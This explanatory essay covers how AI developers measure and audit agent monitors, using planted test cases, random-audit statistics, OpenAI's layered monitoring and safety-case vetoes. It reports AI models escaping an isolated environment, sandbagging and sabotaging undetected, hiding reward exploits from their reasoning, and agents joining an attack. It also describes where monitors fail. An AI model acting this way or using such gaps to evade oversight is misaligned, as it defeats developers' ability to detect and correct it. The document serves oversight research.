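A developer can test a monitor on bad patches that its own staff wrote, much as Rahman's principal tests Robinson with secret requests to shirk. If the monitor catches all 30 planted patches, the developer can be fairly confident that it catches at least 90 per cent of patches like them. A monitor that catches exactly 90 per cent would catch all 30 only about 4 per cent of the time, since 0.9³⁰ is about 0.042.

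Results on planted holes may not carry over to accidental ones, because planted holes may be easier to spot and a model may recognise the test. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stopping its progress if this exceeds a set limit. That helps only to the extent that developers can detect when a model recognises a test.

Testing on a recorded incident avoids part of the problem, because nobody had to invent the bad behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists such tests alongside simulated attacks and audits of current traffic. The July replay was a test of this kind. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the monitors, so good results on the July agents may not carry over to agents that do something new.

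A real incident in September is better evidence in that respect. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a model in training found a way to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But one caught escape doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody can count the unnoticed escapes.

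### Reading patches at random

Random audits address the question that planted cases leave open, which is how often things go wrong in real work. The engineer draws patches at random and examines each one thoroughly. Count it as a failure whenever she finds a bad patch that the second model approved. If failures make up a share *p* of all patches, the chance that *n* random audits include none is

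(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 per cent and *n* at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. So if she finds no failures in 300 audits, either the failure rate is below about 1 per cent or she has had luck that comes about one time in twenty. Statisticians say that the rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For other numbers of clean audits, the limit is approximately 3/*n*.

| Audits with no failures | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Time needed at thirty a week |
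|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 week |
| 300 | 1% | 10 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 2 years |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | about 190 years |

A limit of 1 per cent is useful but not very reassuring, because the agent writes 10,000 patches in ten weeks and nearly 100 of them could be failures. If she finds one failure among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that she recognises every failure she sees. If she recognises only half of them, 300 clean audits show that *recognised* failures are below 1 per cent, so the true limit is about 2 per cent. In general,

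limit on the true rate ≈ 3 / (*nd*)

where *d* is the share of failures she recognises. If *d* is zero, the audits establish nothing, however many she does. The company can estimate *d* by slipping planted patches into her sample. If she catches 36 of 40, *d* is about 0.9 and the limit is about 1.1 per cent, with some further uncertainty because 40 is a small number. Random audits and planted cases therefore need each other.

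The draw must also be unpredictable. If the agent can tell which patches she will read, a clean sample is weak evidence about the rest. The result also applies only to the ten weeks she sampled. A new version of the agent may behave differently, and so may the same version if it gets access to something new.

This method works least well for rare disasters. If one patch in 10,000 would expose every account, a random sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. To prevent a failure like that, the company would do better to rely on software that makes the database refuse any request that would expose every account.

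### People at the end

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that people increasingly regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't remove. But the person overseeing a system has to be able to recognise when something is wrong and have the power to act. An engineer who can spot a bad patch but can't stop the merge is responsible for the result without being able to change it. Gaube and colleagues warn that such an arrangement creates an illusion of human control.

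They also divide oversight into layers with different jobs. One person may correct single outputs as they appear, while developers look for patterns over weeks and a compliance officer enforces legal duties. The engineer's random audits mostly belong with the slower search for patterns. The audits can show that the second model is missing too much, but the company may already have merged the patches by then.

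### Where the checks end at OpenAI

OpenAI published an outline of its monitoring layers in October 2026. For most of the activity they cover, probes check a model's activations for warning signs, a reviewing model reads what the probes flag, and an investigating agent examines what the reviewer flags. For sensitive work, a further automated stage compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person. High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes.

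People are therefore the last check only on cases that several automated stages have passed on. Diario TI explains that OpenAI sends on a random 5 per cent of unflagged activity because it's still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. That sample goes to the reviewing model, so it can reveal what the probes miss only if the reviewer catches it. To measure how much the reviewer misses, somebody has to audit the cases it lets through. OpenAI's audits of internal traffic could do this if they include such cases.

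NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI doesn't routinely send flagged cases from external use to its own human reviewers. The system can pause some conversations and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. In those cases, the final human check is the customer, who may know much less about the model than OpenAI's staff do.

Some of OpenAI's rules make stopping the default. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one from August. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The September guidelines also recommend an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A timer that does this is simple enough to meet Anderson's standard. It protects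 against staff who don't respond, but not against misbehaviour that never raises an alert.

OpenAI also tries not to teach its models to evade the monitors. If training lowered a model's reward whenever a monitor caught it misbehaving, the model might learn to hide it, and OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting flaws in their rewards while leaving this out of their reasoning. It therefore leaves the reward unchanged when one of these monitors raises an alert. This protects the monitor's usefulness as a check, but OpenAI then has to correct the misbehaviour some other way.

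### A model whose reasoning reveals less

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes the model's alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning trace and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

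The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak, who is "deeply worried" by the trend. He considers monitoring reasoning traces a core part of OpenAI's strategy, with "no good substitute now".

The change also makes one encouraging result harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The count would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitors caught half as large a share of the cases.

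That probably isn't the whole explanation. Astra also does better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, and the evidence of evasion comes mostly from cases where researchers told the model to evade. Still, OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment besides reading the reasoning trace.

### Safety cases and vetoes

People make the final decision on whether to continue a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the September document behind the guidelines, argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably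 safe to deploy in a given context.

OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it's hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Under its guidelines, several senior leaders would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. Those in charge of the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

Any one leader could veto a run, but they would all read the same safety case. If its evidence comes from a monitor that missed something, they could all approve the run in good faith. Adding more vetoes protects better against a careless or overruled leader than against an error in the evidence all the leaders rely on.

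Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards for release decisions, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The last check is therefore inside the company. The process also depends increasingly on evidence from AI, since Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models.

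### Ratings by one's own models, and outsiders

Anthropic has a similar difficulty in measuring its own progress. In September 2026, it estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had made the ratings. If the rater had the same bias in both months, the large rise would be more trustworthy than the exact figure of 26 per cent. People could estimate the bias by rating a random sample of the work themselves.

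Outside investigators can check some claims after the event. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the July incident. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigation gave much more detail than a company's summary normally would, but it came out about six weeks after the attack.

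In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. There was still no consensus on basic standards for such evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek news report. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an early example of such access, a three-week exercise in which staff from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's code, monitor prompts and internal documents and found several new vulnerabilities.

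An evaluator with such access could choose the random sample, plant the test cases and keep a copy of the log's fingerprints. Those powers matter more than working on site, because an evaluator who sees only the cases a company selects can't estimate how often things go wrong. OpenAI's public reports of misbehaviour have the same limit. When it released six in September, it said they described individual cases and didn't indicate how frequent such behaviour was.

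How capable developers make their AI may soon depend on how well they can monitor it. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. Before crossing the first limit, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor their models. OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But according to InfoCom, the perplexity figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't say who would enforce the limits.
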